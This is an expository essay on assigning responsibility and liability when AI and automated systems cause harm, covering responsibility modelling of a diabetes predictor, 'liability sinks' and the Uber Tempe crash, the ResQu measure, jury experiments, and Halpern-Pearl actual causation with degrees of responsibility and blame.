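The clinic staff are an example of what the philosopher Frank Hindriks calls insignificant hands. Thousands of missing test results affect the predictor, but any one of them makes almost no difference. The staff also kept the records to treat patients, and the developers put those records to a new use. Ryan and colleagues still think it could be proper to ask a clinician about gaps in the records if the answer would lead to better record-keeping.

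To reduce the risk, the analysis adds a task, "compensation for bias", and gives it to the AI developer, who has the necessary skills. The developer is to estimate the missing values, a technique called imputation. Ryan Conmy and colleagues used a form of imputation in which additional machine learning predicts each missing value from the values that are present.

As a rough example, a developer might have 2,000 records from patients with low deprivation and 100 from patients with high deprivation, each with 20 measurements. If values were missing independently at rates of 5% and 15% respectively, discarding every incomplete record would leave about 717 records from the first group (2,000 × 0.95²⁰) and 4 from the second (100 × 0.85²⁰). The real loss would be smaller because missing values cluster when a patient misses an appointment. Imputation would keep all 100 high-deprivation records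 usable, but even perfect imputation would leave the ratio at 20:1, so the developer would also have to give the rarer records more weight in training or obtain more of them.

Imputation can also add errors. The model that fills the gaps learns mainly from patients with low deprivation, so it may make other patients look more like those patients than they are. Ryan Conmy and colleagues warn that imputation can introduce bias, and their clinical expert noted that a missing value can itself be a symptom, since a patient may have missed a test because of another illness. Imputation also cannot help with groups of patients who are entirely absent from the data.

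Some risk therefore remains after the developer has done the new task. The developer is answerable if the training is still insufficient, but has a good justification if they reduced the bias as far as possible and disclosed the rest. The remaining risk goes into the safety case, where regulators and clinicians can decide whether to accept it. The clinician who relies on a wrong prediction is still answerable for the treatment and may have to pay compensation. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the clinician is in effect a liability sink.

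They argue that the clinician is at least better informed and can question predictions for patients with high deprivation. That depends on someone telling clinicians about the problem, which is another duty that must be assigned to someone. The information is also hard to act on, because a clinician who knows that a "low risk" rating is less reliable for a patient still doesn't know whether to treat him.

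The first version of the analysis also gave clinicians more to do. Ryan and colleagues published an extract with seven possible failures and a remedy for each, and four of the seven remedies rely on the clinician's expertise. Several also rely on the program's explanations of its predictions, which can be ambiguous because some measurements influence "high" and "low" ratings to a similar extent. Ryan and colleagues noticed that these remedies could overload clinicians and lengthen consultations. A remedy for one failure can cause another, so a team that uses the method should apply the guidewords again after adding tasks.

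### RACI tables and STPA

Many organisations record duties in a RACI table instead, with an R for whoever does a task and an A for whoever answers for its completion. Being "accountable" in this sense doesn't imply deserving blame. RACI tables are quick to make and easy to check, because a row without an R is a task nobody does.

For the diabetes predictor, a RACI table might have one row for keeping patient records, with an R for the clinic staff, and another for training the predictor, with an R for the developer. Even with both rows complete, the table doesn't show that the developer depends on the staff's records, or that records good enough for treating patients may be too poor for training. The "uses" line in a York diagram shows the dependence, which prompts the team to ask about the records' quality. The team could then record the answer equally well in a new row of the RACI table.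 Ryan and colleagues also object that RACI tables are too coarse for the supply chain of a learned component and for establishing legal liability.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a manager, an operator or a piece of software, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. Analysts write down each controller's responsibilities, meaning what it must do to keep the system safe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to losses. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide to using the method on real projects.

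*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists the ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. These categories resemble the York guidewords, but STPA requires the analyst to be more specific. In an example from *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023), the computer shifts a car into park while the car is moving. This description identifies the controller, the command and the circumstances that make the command dangerous.

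If an analyst applied STPA to the diabetes predictor, the clinician would be a controller, treatment would be the control action and the patient's health would be the process. One unsafe control action would be not prescribing treatment when the patient's risk is high. In STPA, controllers act on a model of the process, and accidents often happen because this model is wrong. Here, the clinician believes the risk is low because the program rated it low. The analyst would then look for feedback that could correct this belief in time, such as an early follow-up test. A York diagram has no symbol for feedback or for what an actor believes, so a team using one could easily overlook this remedy.

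The clinic staff are harder to fit into STPA. They give no commands to the predictor and may not know that it exists, so an analyst would probably consider them only when asking why the prediction was wrong. STPA also doesn't determine who would be answerable or liable after an accident, because its purpose is to prevent losses. But it can lead to duties being changed, and Thomas lists modifying responsibilities as a possible solution to an unsafe scenario.

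### How much depends on the analysts

Analysts can apply guidewords only to what they have drawn, and different people draw different things. In a doctoral study reported in *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis*, Simpson (2017) gave seven people a tutorial in a notation descended from the St Andrews one and asked them to model the same meeting-scheduling system. One participant's diagram had seven elements and another's had dozens. One participant added an administrator who wasn't in the description, and another didn't include the scheduling software as an actor. Some participants had little modelling experience, and a team of specialists would probably do better than one person working from a tutorial. The study also didn't test the York notation.

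Simpson wrote software that searches diagrams for duties without an actor and for overloaded actors. This makes the search consistent, but the software can't find a duty that nobody drew. Conversation can reveal such omissions. One participant had omitted the attendees' role in choosing a meeting's date, and saw the mistake as soon as it came up in the interview. Sommerville likewise thinks much of the value of these models comes from the discussions needed to make them.

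The labels for responsibility are also a matter of judgement. In the first version of their method, Ryan and colleagues analysed the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. They labelled the company's responsibility for its inadequate risk analysis as only causal, because its staff had been under great pressure. In the 2025 version, they labelled the company answerable and treated the pressure as a justification that individuals might offer.

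Even a diagram that everyone agrees on can be misleading. Sommerville describes a hospital where ward nurses had a duty to update a database whenever a bed became free. A diagram would show this duty as assigned, yet the database was rarely accurate. Nurses put patient care first and often updated it late. Sometimes they delayed on purpose, to keep a bed for a patient whose operation might otherwise have been cancelled. The manager in charge of bed allocation couldn't order them to stop, because nurses reported to a different part of the hospital. Researchers discovered this by observing the staff at work, which Sommerville admits most projects have neither the time nor the money to do. The staff who keep the diabetes records may well have similar priorities. If so, a new rule requiring them to fill every gap would achieve little.

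York diagrams also don't weigh causes. A line from one missed blood test looks the same as a line from the 20:1 imbalance in the whole database. Ryan and colleagues leave the likelihood and severity of each failure, and its relative contribution to the harm, to later work. They also argue that nobody can establish an unequivocal causal link between flawed training data and poor predictions, because the model is a black box. This seems too pessimistic about error rates. The developer could retrain the predictor on more balanced data and compare the two versions on patients with high deprivation whose data wasn't used to train either one. A clear difference in error rates would be good evidence that the imbalance matters, even if it couldn't explain the prediction for a particular patient.

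In 2025, Ryan and colleagues could offer only their two examples and positive first reactions from experts as evidence that the method works. They called for a formal study with safety practitioners in industry or a trial on a real safety case. They also suggested returning to the diabetes diagrams if the predictor is ever involved in an accident, to see whether the analysis had found the relevant problems. An easier test would be to have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare the missing duties they find. If the lists hardly overlapped, a safety case that relied on one team's diagram would probably be missing some duties.

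## Human operators who absorb blame for the system

A clinician who relies on a wrong prediction from the diabetes program may be liable for an error that began in the training data. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare people in this position to a heat sink, which takes up unwanted heat from a machine. By their definition, a clinician is a liability sink if they absorb liability for the consequences of an AI system's recommendation "without having sufficient understanding or practical control over how those recommendations were reached". A surgeon who is liable for her own slip of the hand isn't a liability sink.

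"Moral crumple zone" is an older term for something similar. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took it from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She uses it for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her definition includes both moral and legal responsibility, but she says her subject is how the public perceives blame, not legal liability.

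One of her examples shows that a person can be a moral crumple zone without being a liability sink. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning had misled them. It stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators listed several causes, including the warnings and the crew's training, but American headlines concentrated on the mistakes of the pilots, who had died and could not be punished.

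Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the software. She doesn't think every accident with a complex machine creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's claim about timing is plausible, but she bases it on a handful of famous cases.

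### The argument that this is unfair

The complaint about liability sinks can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The system's design gives the operator the last chance to prevent a harm.
2. The operator lacks the time or information to use that chance.
3. Courts, employers or the public hold the operator responsible for not using it.
4. It is unfair to hold people responsible for failing to do what they could not reasonably have done.

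Health services' rules often give a clinician the last chance to prevent harm. Under NHS England's guidance, a healthcare professional must take the final decision when AI supports it. But a person may have too little time or information to use that chance. Lawton and colleagues point out that in many Tesla collisions the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact. Most drivers need more than a second to react and start braking, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres each second. A doctor has more time but may not know, for example, that a program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

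The doctor is also the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the software company must find a defect in an opaque program and prove that it caused the harm, which requires expensive experts. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital can pay because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. Lawton and colleagues infer that clinicians will absorb the liability from these incentives in English law, not from a count of lawsuits. Operators don't always take all the blame, though. In 2025, a Florida jury put a third of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla.

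*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit damages a doctor professionally and personally even if the hospital pays, and that this arrangement gives software companies little reason to make their products better than profitability requires. Lawton and colleagues add that the hospital pays only because a court has found the doctor at fault. Clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress even when the fault was in the organisation.

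A better reply is that the operator may also be at fault. An operator who accepts a job watching a machine and then doesn't watch it has failed to do something she could have done, so the premise about time and information is false in her case. Defenders of operators can respond that people are predictably bad at this job. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness tends to decline as automation increases, and that their skills decay when they seldom use them. If a company puts 100 people in such a job and can expect 30 of them to lose concentration, it is at fault for relying on them. But that doesn't clear the 30, since the other 70 managed to pay attention. Both the company and the inattentive operator can be at fault, in which case the liability-sink complaint is only that the company escapes blame.

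Designers can also change the operator's job. Google's self-driving car programme stopped designing cars that needed to hand control back to a person in difficult situations, because it decided that it couldn't do this reliably. Lawton and colleagues suggest that medical AI should give predictions instead of recommendations. A diabetes program might show how each treatment would change the patient's risk of a heart attack, and the doctor and patient would discuss the options. The doctor would still be liable for the decision, but would understand it better. This doesn't help much if the predictions are wrong, because the doctor often can't check them. Lawton and colleagues propose reforming product liability law to deal with defective information of this kind.

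### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own self-driving software. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected an object but kept reclassifying it. Each time, the software lost its information about the woman's path, so it couldn't predict correctly where she was going, and it warned the driver too late. Uber's engineers had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and had made their own software suppress some warnings because it gave too many false alarms. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it did little to check that the remaining person was paying attention.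 The safety driver was distracted and intervened too late.

*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) sorts the NTSB's findings on the crash by role. Of the 17 findings in its table, 11 describe something that contributed to the crash. Six of these concern Uber, three concern regulators and lawmakers, one is the driver's inattention, and one is the pedestrian's decision to cross where there was no crosswalk. Most of the remaining findings rule out possible factors, such as the driver's training and the condition of the car.

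The legal outcome was very different from this distribution. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with the victim's family without admitting liability, so no court examined its part in the crash. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues caution that the number of safety measures a company was in charge of may not indicate the size of its contribution, so six findings against one do not prove that Uber was six times as responsible. They also note that the driver could have intervened as soon as she saw the pedestrian, without waiting for the software. An attentive driver might therefore have prevented the death despite Uber's failures.

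Ryan and colleagues later drew York diagrams of the crash. The initial model shows the company's duties, the software's task and the driver's task, with Uber subordinate to the federal regulator, although the regulator had made safety assessments voluntary. The two versions of the analysis label the actors differently after the crash:

| Actor | Role before the crash | Failure | Label in the first version | Label in the 2025 version |
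|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Maintain a just safety culture | Insufficient | Attributable | Answerable |
| Uber | Analyse the risks of the tests | Insufficient | Causal only | Answerable |
| Driving software | Warn of a collision* | Late | Causal only | Causal only |
| Safety driver | Watch the road and intervene | Insufficient and late | Accountable, and liable for endangerment | Answerable, and liable for endangerment |
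| Pedestrian | Follow the rules of the road | Crossed illegally | Not in the diagram | Causal only |

In the first version, the driver is the only actor who deserves blame. Ryan and colleagues chose the milder label for Uber's risk analysis because its staff were under pressure. That pressure reasonably excuses an employee, but it is a weak excuse for the company, which was responsible for how it treated its staff. The first diagram itself therefore came close to making the driver a moral crumple zone. The 2025 version is fairer to her because Uber also has to answer for its risk analysis.

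The first version left the pedestrian out because she had no task in the system. Ryan and colleagues included her in 2025, citing the NTSB's finding that she had broken Arizona law by crossing there and that drugs had possibly impaired her judgement. They add that she would have been answerable if she had survived. This is an odd consequence of replacing attributability with answerability, because her death means she can't be asked for a justification but doesn't change whether she chose to cross.

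The driver only partly fits the definition of a liability sink. She alone faced criminal punishment, though Uber and the regulators had also contributed to the accident, and the late warning gave her less time to react. But she didn't need to understand the software to see a person in the road. The strongest complaint about the outcome is that no court examined Uber's liability, which is why Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity.

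### Measuring the operator's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University propose measuring an operator's share of causal responsibility by how much of the outcome the automation does not already determine. The share is 0 if you can predict every action of the combined system from the automation's output, and 1 if the output doesn't help you predict them at all.

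The formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the action finally taken and Y is the automation's output. H(Z) is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An action that is equally likely to be "accept" or "reject" has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is always the same has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know the automation's output.

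Suppose a program inspects factory parts and recommends rejecting half of them. A worker makes the final decision. Four ways of working give these shares:

| The worker | H(Z) | H(Z given Y) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Follows it 9 times in 10, whatever it recommends | 1 | 0.47 | 47% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0% |

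In the second row, the worker changes only a tenth of the decisions but has a share of nearly half, because it is hard to predict which ones the worker will change. The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A worker who does the opposite of every recommendation changes every outcome but gets a share of zero, because the program's output perfectly predicts what the worker will do.

Douer and Meyer mostly apply the formula to rational operators who know how good the automation is and combine its output with their own observations. Sensitivity measures how well the automation or the operator can tell a real target from a false one. If each kind of mistake is given the same weight for both, the human share falls as the automation improves and rises as the operator improves. In their example, it drops below 20% when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the human. They conclude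 that requiring a "human in the loop" doesn't guarantee the human any real influence. They illustrate this with an autonomous weapon whose operator must approve each attack but usually has good reason to trust the machine.

In the model, the operator's share of responsibility is the same whether she has to approve each action or can only stop it, because the model leaves out time. For a driver with two seconds to react, the difference between approving and stopping could determine whether she has any control.

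Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students judged whether rectangles on a screen represented intact or defective factory items. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's result for each item. The researchers made the task easy for half the students and hard for the others. Each student judged 100 items with an accurate system, which caught 87% of defects, and 100 with a less accurate one, which caught 69%. Students lost more points for accepting a defective item than for rejecting an intact one.

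| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the order of the four conditions correctly, but its predictions were far off when the system was much better than the student. These students relied too much on their own eyes and would have done better to obey the light. Their measured responsibility was high because they interfered too much. A designer who increases the human share of responsibility could therefore make the system less safe.

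### A case from a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that one of 30 milk containers is empty, an operator presses a button that floods the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk.

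There are about 3,900 correct alerts for every false one. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a container was empty was right 90% of the time. If an alert comes when the operator thinks the container still has milk in it, there is still a 99.8% chance that it is empty, because false alerts are so rare. Climbing up to check would delay production at a cost of 750 shekels, so the expected cost of checking is about 748 shekels. Pressing the button on a full container costs 5,040 shekels, but this is so unlikely that the expected cost is only about 11 shekels. A rational operator therefore always obeys the alert, which makes the human share zero.

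Douer and colleagues then asked five people at the factory about three invented incidents. Their answers showed that an operator there could be blamed for obeying an alert or for questioning one. In one incident, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator in the survey thought his fictitious colleague had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. In another incident, the operator distrusted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Most respondents thought he had acted properly, but three of the five still held him responsible for the delay.

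Douer and colleagues say that five answers are only anecdotal. The supervisor's judgement may also have been more reasonable than they suggest. In the 2,000-litre incident, the supervisor had filled the container only half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. On the factory's figures, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds 13% (750 ÷ 5,790), and anyone who knew when the container had been filled would have estimated a much higher chance. The real supervisor said the operator should have called to ask. The zero share is an average over all alerts, so it doesn't show that the operator made the right choice in this case.

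The same problem would arise at Tempe. If a safety driver never intervenes, the automation determines everything the car does, so her measured share of responsibility is zero. The formula gives the same result for a driver who watches carefully and rightly trusts the car as for one who watches her phone. Douer and Meyer designed ResQu for comparing systems before anyone builds them, and it is much better suited to that than to judging an operator after an accident. For single events, they point to a measure with the same formula as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

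### How people assign blame

Experiments can test whether people blame operators too much. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical cars with a main driver who steers and a second driver who can take over. Each driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.

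When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes and one was a machine, they blamed the machine less. The first result counts against the idea that people always blame the human, but the second supports the liability-sink claim for crashes like Tempe, where the software failed and the driver didn't correct it. The participants were judging stories, and public attitudes may have changed since as automated cars have become more familiar.

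In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and varied what they read about AI. If an AI system had found the abnormality, 73% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 79% in the cancer case. If the AI had missed it too, the figures were 50% and about 64%, roughly the same as when the radiologist had used no AI. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they had read that the AI often raised false alarms.

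The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of this experiment. The results show that disagreeing with a correct AI system can make a doctor look more negligent, and that making the same mistake as an AI system offers little protection. They don't show that doctors absorb the developer's liability, because participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, not how to divide liability between the radiologist and the software company. Together, the experiments give moderate support to the claim that people blame operators too readily when a machine has also failed. They give little evidence about operators who couldn't have prevented the harm.

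Many doctors already expect to be blamed. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that a psychiatrist who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. According to Mondaq, the doctors' organisation Medical Protection has called for law reform to protect doctors whose decisions AI influences. Lawton and colleagues predict that many clinicians will switch the AI off. If the participants in Bernstein's experiment are typical of jurors, switching it off would protect those clinicians from having a correct AI finding used against them in court, but their patients would lose any benefit the AI could have provided.

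## Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Douer and Meyer's formula gives an operator's average share of responsibility over many decisions, but an investigator usually has to explain a single crash. Researchers call a cause of one particular event an actual cause, to distinguish it from a general cause, such as smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

In a toy example, a car crashes if the driver isn't looking and either the pedestrian detector is late or automatic braking is disabled. All three faults occur, and the car hits someone. Under the but-for test, only the driver is a cause, because fixing either machine fault alone would have left the other.

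### Structural causal models

The analysis starts with a structural causal model of the toy car. It has four variables, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- D: the driver is not looking.
- L: the detector is late.
- B: automatic braking is disabled.
- C: the car crashes.

The equation for the crash is

C = min(D, max(L, B))

The maximum is 1 if at least one machine fault occurs, and the minimum is 1 only if the driver is also not looking. Factors outside the model, such as a ringing phone or a manager's order, determine D, L and B.

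The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the values on the right determine the value on the left but not the reverse. The analyst answers a "what if" question with an intervention, which replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting L to 0 gives C = min(1, max(0, 1)) = 1, so the car would still have crashed if the detector had been on time. Setting C to 0 changes nothing about the driver or the machine.

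These equations are deterministic, although a real detector is late only some of the time. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* recommends keeping them deterministic and adding variables for whatever made the difference, such as fog, or combining all such conditions into one background variable. The analyst can then express uncertainty as probabilities over the background conditions. The equations already describe causal influence, but they only state what would happen under each intervention. The definition uses them to find the causes of one event, so it is not circular.

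### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made it simpler and stricter. In the modified version, a fact or set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome all actually happened.
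2. The outcome would not have happened if the facts had been different in some way. When checking this, the analyst may hold any other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The third condition prevents an analyst from adding irrelevant facts, such as the driver's sneeze, to a genuine cause. Applied to the toy car, the definition gives these results:

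| Facts changed | Does the car still crash? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The driver looks | No | His inattention is a cause |
| The detector is on time | Yes | Its lateness is not a cause by itself |
| Braking is enabled | Yes | Disabling it is not a cause by itself |
| The detector is on time and braking is enabled | No | The two machine faults together are a cause |
| The driver looks and the detector is on time | No | Not a cause, because the driver's inattention is enough |

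Halpern calls each machine fault "part of a cause", and thinks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often such a part. So the definition covers the machine faults that the but-for test missed.

None of these results required holding another variable fixed. Doing so matters when one potential cause takes effect before another, as when Suzy's rock reached the bottle before Billy's. Halpern's model has a variable for each rock that records whether it hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock didn't, so the analyst may hold that fact fixed while removing Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle without it, whatever else is held fixed.

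The earlier versions also let the analyst give other variables values that they didn't actually have. The analyst could imagine that the braking worked, find that the crash then depended on the detector, and call the detector's lateness a cause by itself. This freedom gives strange results in other cases. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets no votes. The earlier versions count the two people who voted for B as causes of A's victory, but the modified version does not.

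### Degree of responsibility

The definitions so far determine only whether a fault is a cause or part of one. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, adds a degree of responsibility, which distinguishes a voter in a landslide from a voter in a close election. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote would still leave a 10–1 victory. If five other voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make that voter's vote decisive. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, so their degree is 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0 because they didn't cause the victory.

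In the toy car example, the crash depends on the driver without any other change, so his degree of responsibility is 1. The crash depends on the detector's lateness only after one other change, repairing the braking, so the lateness has a degree of 1/2. The disabled braking also has a degree of 1/2, for the same reason.

Each redundant machine fault lowers the degree of responsibility assigned to the others. If a third machine fault had also been enough, each would have a degree of 1/3, and with ten such faults each would have 1/10. The driver's degree would be 1 in every case, because no other fault could substitute for his inattention. A supplier of a bad detector would therefore seem less responsible if the car had more such faults. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under American law, one wrongdoer's responsibility often doesn't shrink merely because another also caused the injury.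 They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. That name fits, because the measure captures how close a fault came to deciding the outcome but gives little information about how bad the fault was.

Halpern's example of two polluters shows how sharply degrees of responsibility can change. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company has a degree of 1. If it takes 50, each has 1/2. If it takes 80, the first company has 1 and the second has 0, because only the first dumped enough to kill the fish by itself. The second company did the same thing in all three cases, and Halpern notes that the law would typically treat it as a contributing cause in the third.

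The toy car's degrees add up to 2. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) apply a version of the measure to signed records of commands between machines. They point out that such degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1. A court that has to divide compensation therefore can't use them directly as percentages.

Engineers can also use the measure before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest that in a fault-tolerant system, no component should have a high degree of responsibility for the desired outcome. When the toy car's driver is looking, its detector is on time and its braking is enabled, no single failure would cause a crash. Each of the three then has a degree of 1/2 for the safe journey. If the company disables the braking, the driver's attention becomes critical and its degree rises to 1, even though he is behaving as before and may not know about the change.

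### Degree of blame

Degrees of responsibility depend on what actually happened, including facts that nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. The analyst works out what the party's degree of responsibility would be if it acted in each situation it considered possible, then averages these degrees, weighted by the probability the party gave each situation.

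Suppose the toy car's driver thought there was a 0.9 probability that both machine parts were working. Suppose also that the company knew it had disabled the braking, thought the detector worked, and thought there was a 0.5 probability that the driver was not looking.

| Party and action | Situation it considered possible | Probability | Degree of responsibility | Contribution to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
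| Driver looks away | Both machine parts work | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver looks away | There is a machine fault | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Company disables braking | Driver is looking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Company disables braking | Driver is not looking | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The driver's degree of blame is 0.1 and the company's is 0.5, which reverses the order of their degrees of responsibility. The driver's degree of responsibility was higher because his was the only fault without a substitute. The company has the higher degree of blame because it expected its decision to be decisive half the time, whereas he thought looking away was unlikely to matter.

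Two changes to the example show where the measure should be used with care. If the company had also known that the detector was late, its blame for disabling the braking would fall to 0.25, because it would have expected a degree of responsibility of only 1/2 whenever the driver looked away. Knowing about more dangers would reduce its blame for each one. If the company had instead told the driver that the braking was disabled, his blame would rise to 1 because he would have known about the fault. The company's blame would stay at 0.5 unless the warning led it to expect a more attentive driver. A warning in the manual could therefore assign the driver more blame than the company without making the car any safer.

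A party's beliefs may also be unreasonable. A driver who is certain that his car is perfect has a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern say the analyst can instead use the beliefs the party should have had. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor didn't know about the danger, her blame is 0 given her own beliefs, but a lawyer can argue that she should have read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. Settling that argument requires a standard of care, which the formula doesn't provide.

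People can also be to blame for an outcome they did not cause. In a firing squad of ten, one marksman has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Calculating blame from what people know after the event is useful for components whose errors are expressed as rates. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that they would not have caught it without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. If a software update raised a detector's misses from 20 to 30 in every million frames, the same calculation would give the update a degree of blame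 of 1/3 for any particular miss. This assumes that the new version still misses every frame the old one missed. Retraining usually fixes some errors and introduces others, in which case the true figure is higher. The developer could check by running the old version on the recorded frames.

### Explaining crashes of simulated cars

The toy car has only eight combinations of faults to check, but a model with 15 such variables has 32,768. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single fact is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on large models. Researchers working with more realistic systems therefore estimate degrees of responsibility from a sample of simulations.

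Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, were the first to use this framework to explain failures of cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by software. They simulated a car whose neural network steers it around obstacles on a track, and collected 32 crashes. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it with all the others removed.

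Two crashes counted as the same only if the car hit the same obstacle, because removing one obstacle sometimes made the car crash into a different one, and the obstacles that remained didn't explain the original crash. The explanations also excluded obstacles that the car had never observed, since those couldn't have affected its steering.

An exhaustive search tries every set of observed obstacles. The faster method first runs simulations with randomly chosen obstacles removed and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. It then puts obstacles back on an empty track, starting with the highest degree, until the original crash recurs. Finally, it removes any that turn out to be unnecessary. With 200 simulations for the estimates, the median results were:

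| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Simulations, exhaustive search | Simulations, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size every time. It was slower than the exhaustive search on simple tracks but took about a third as many simulations on crowded ones. Estimates from only 100 simulations were too rough for the most crowded tracks, where the guided search then needed 1,261 simulations, more than the exhaustive search. Leaving out the final step cut the total to between 105 and 109 simulations but produced explanations with up to three times as many obstacles.

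This method can only remove obstacles, which often gives several of them the same degree of responsibility. In one crash, removing any of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so all five had a degree of 1, although only three belonged to the explanation. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) also allows obstacles to move. It defines an obstacle's distance-weighted responsibility as 1/(1+d), where d is the distance from the original scene to the nearest crash-free version in which that obstacle is changed. The five scores of 1 became 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the obstacles in the explanation.

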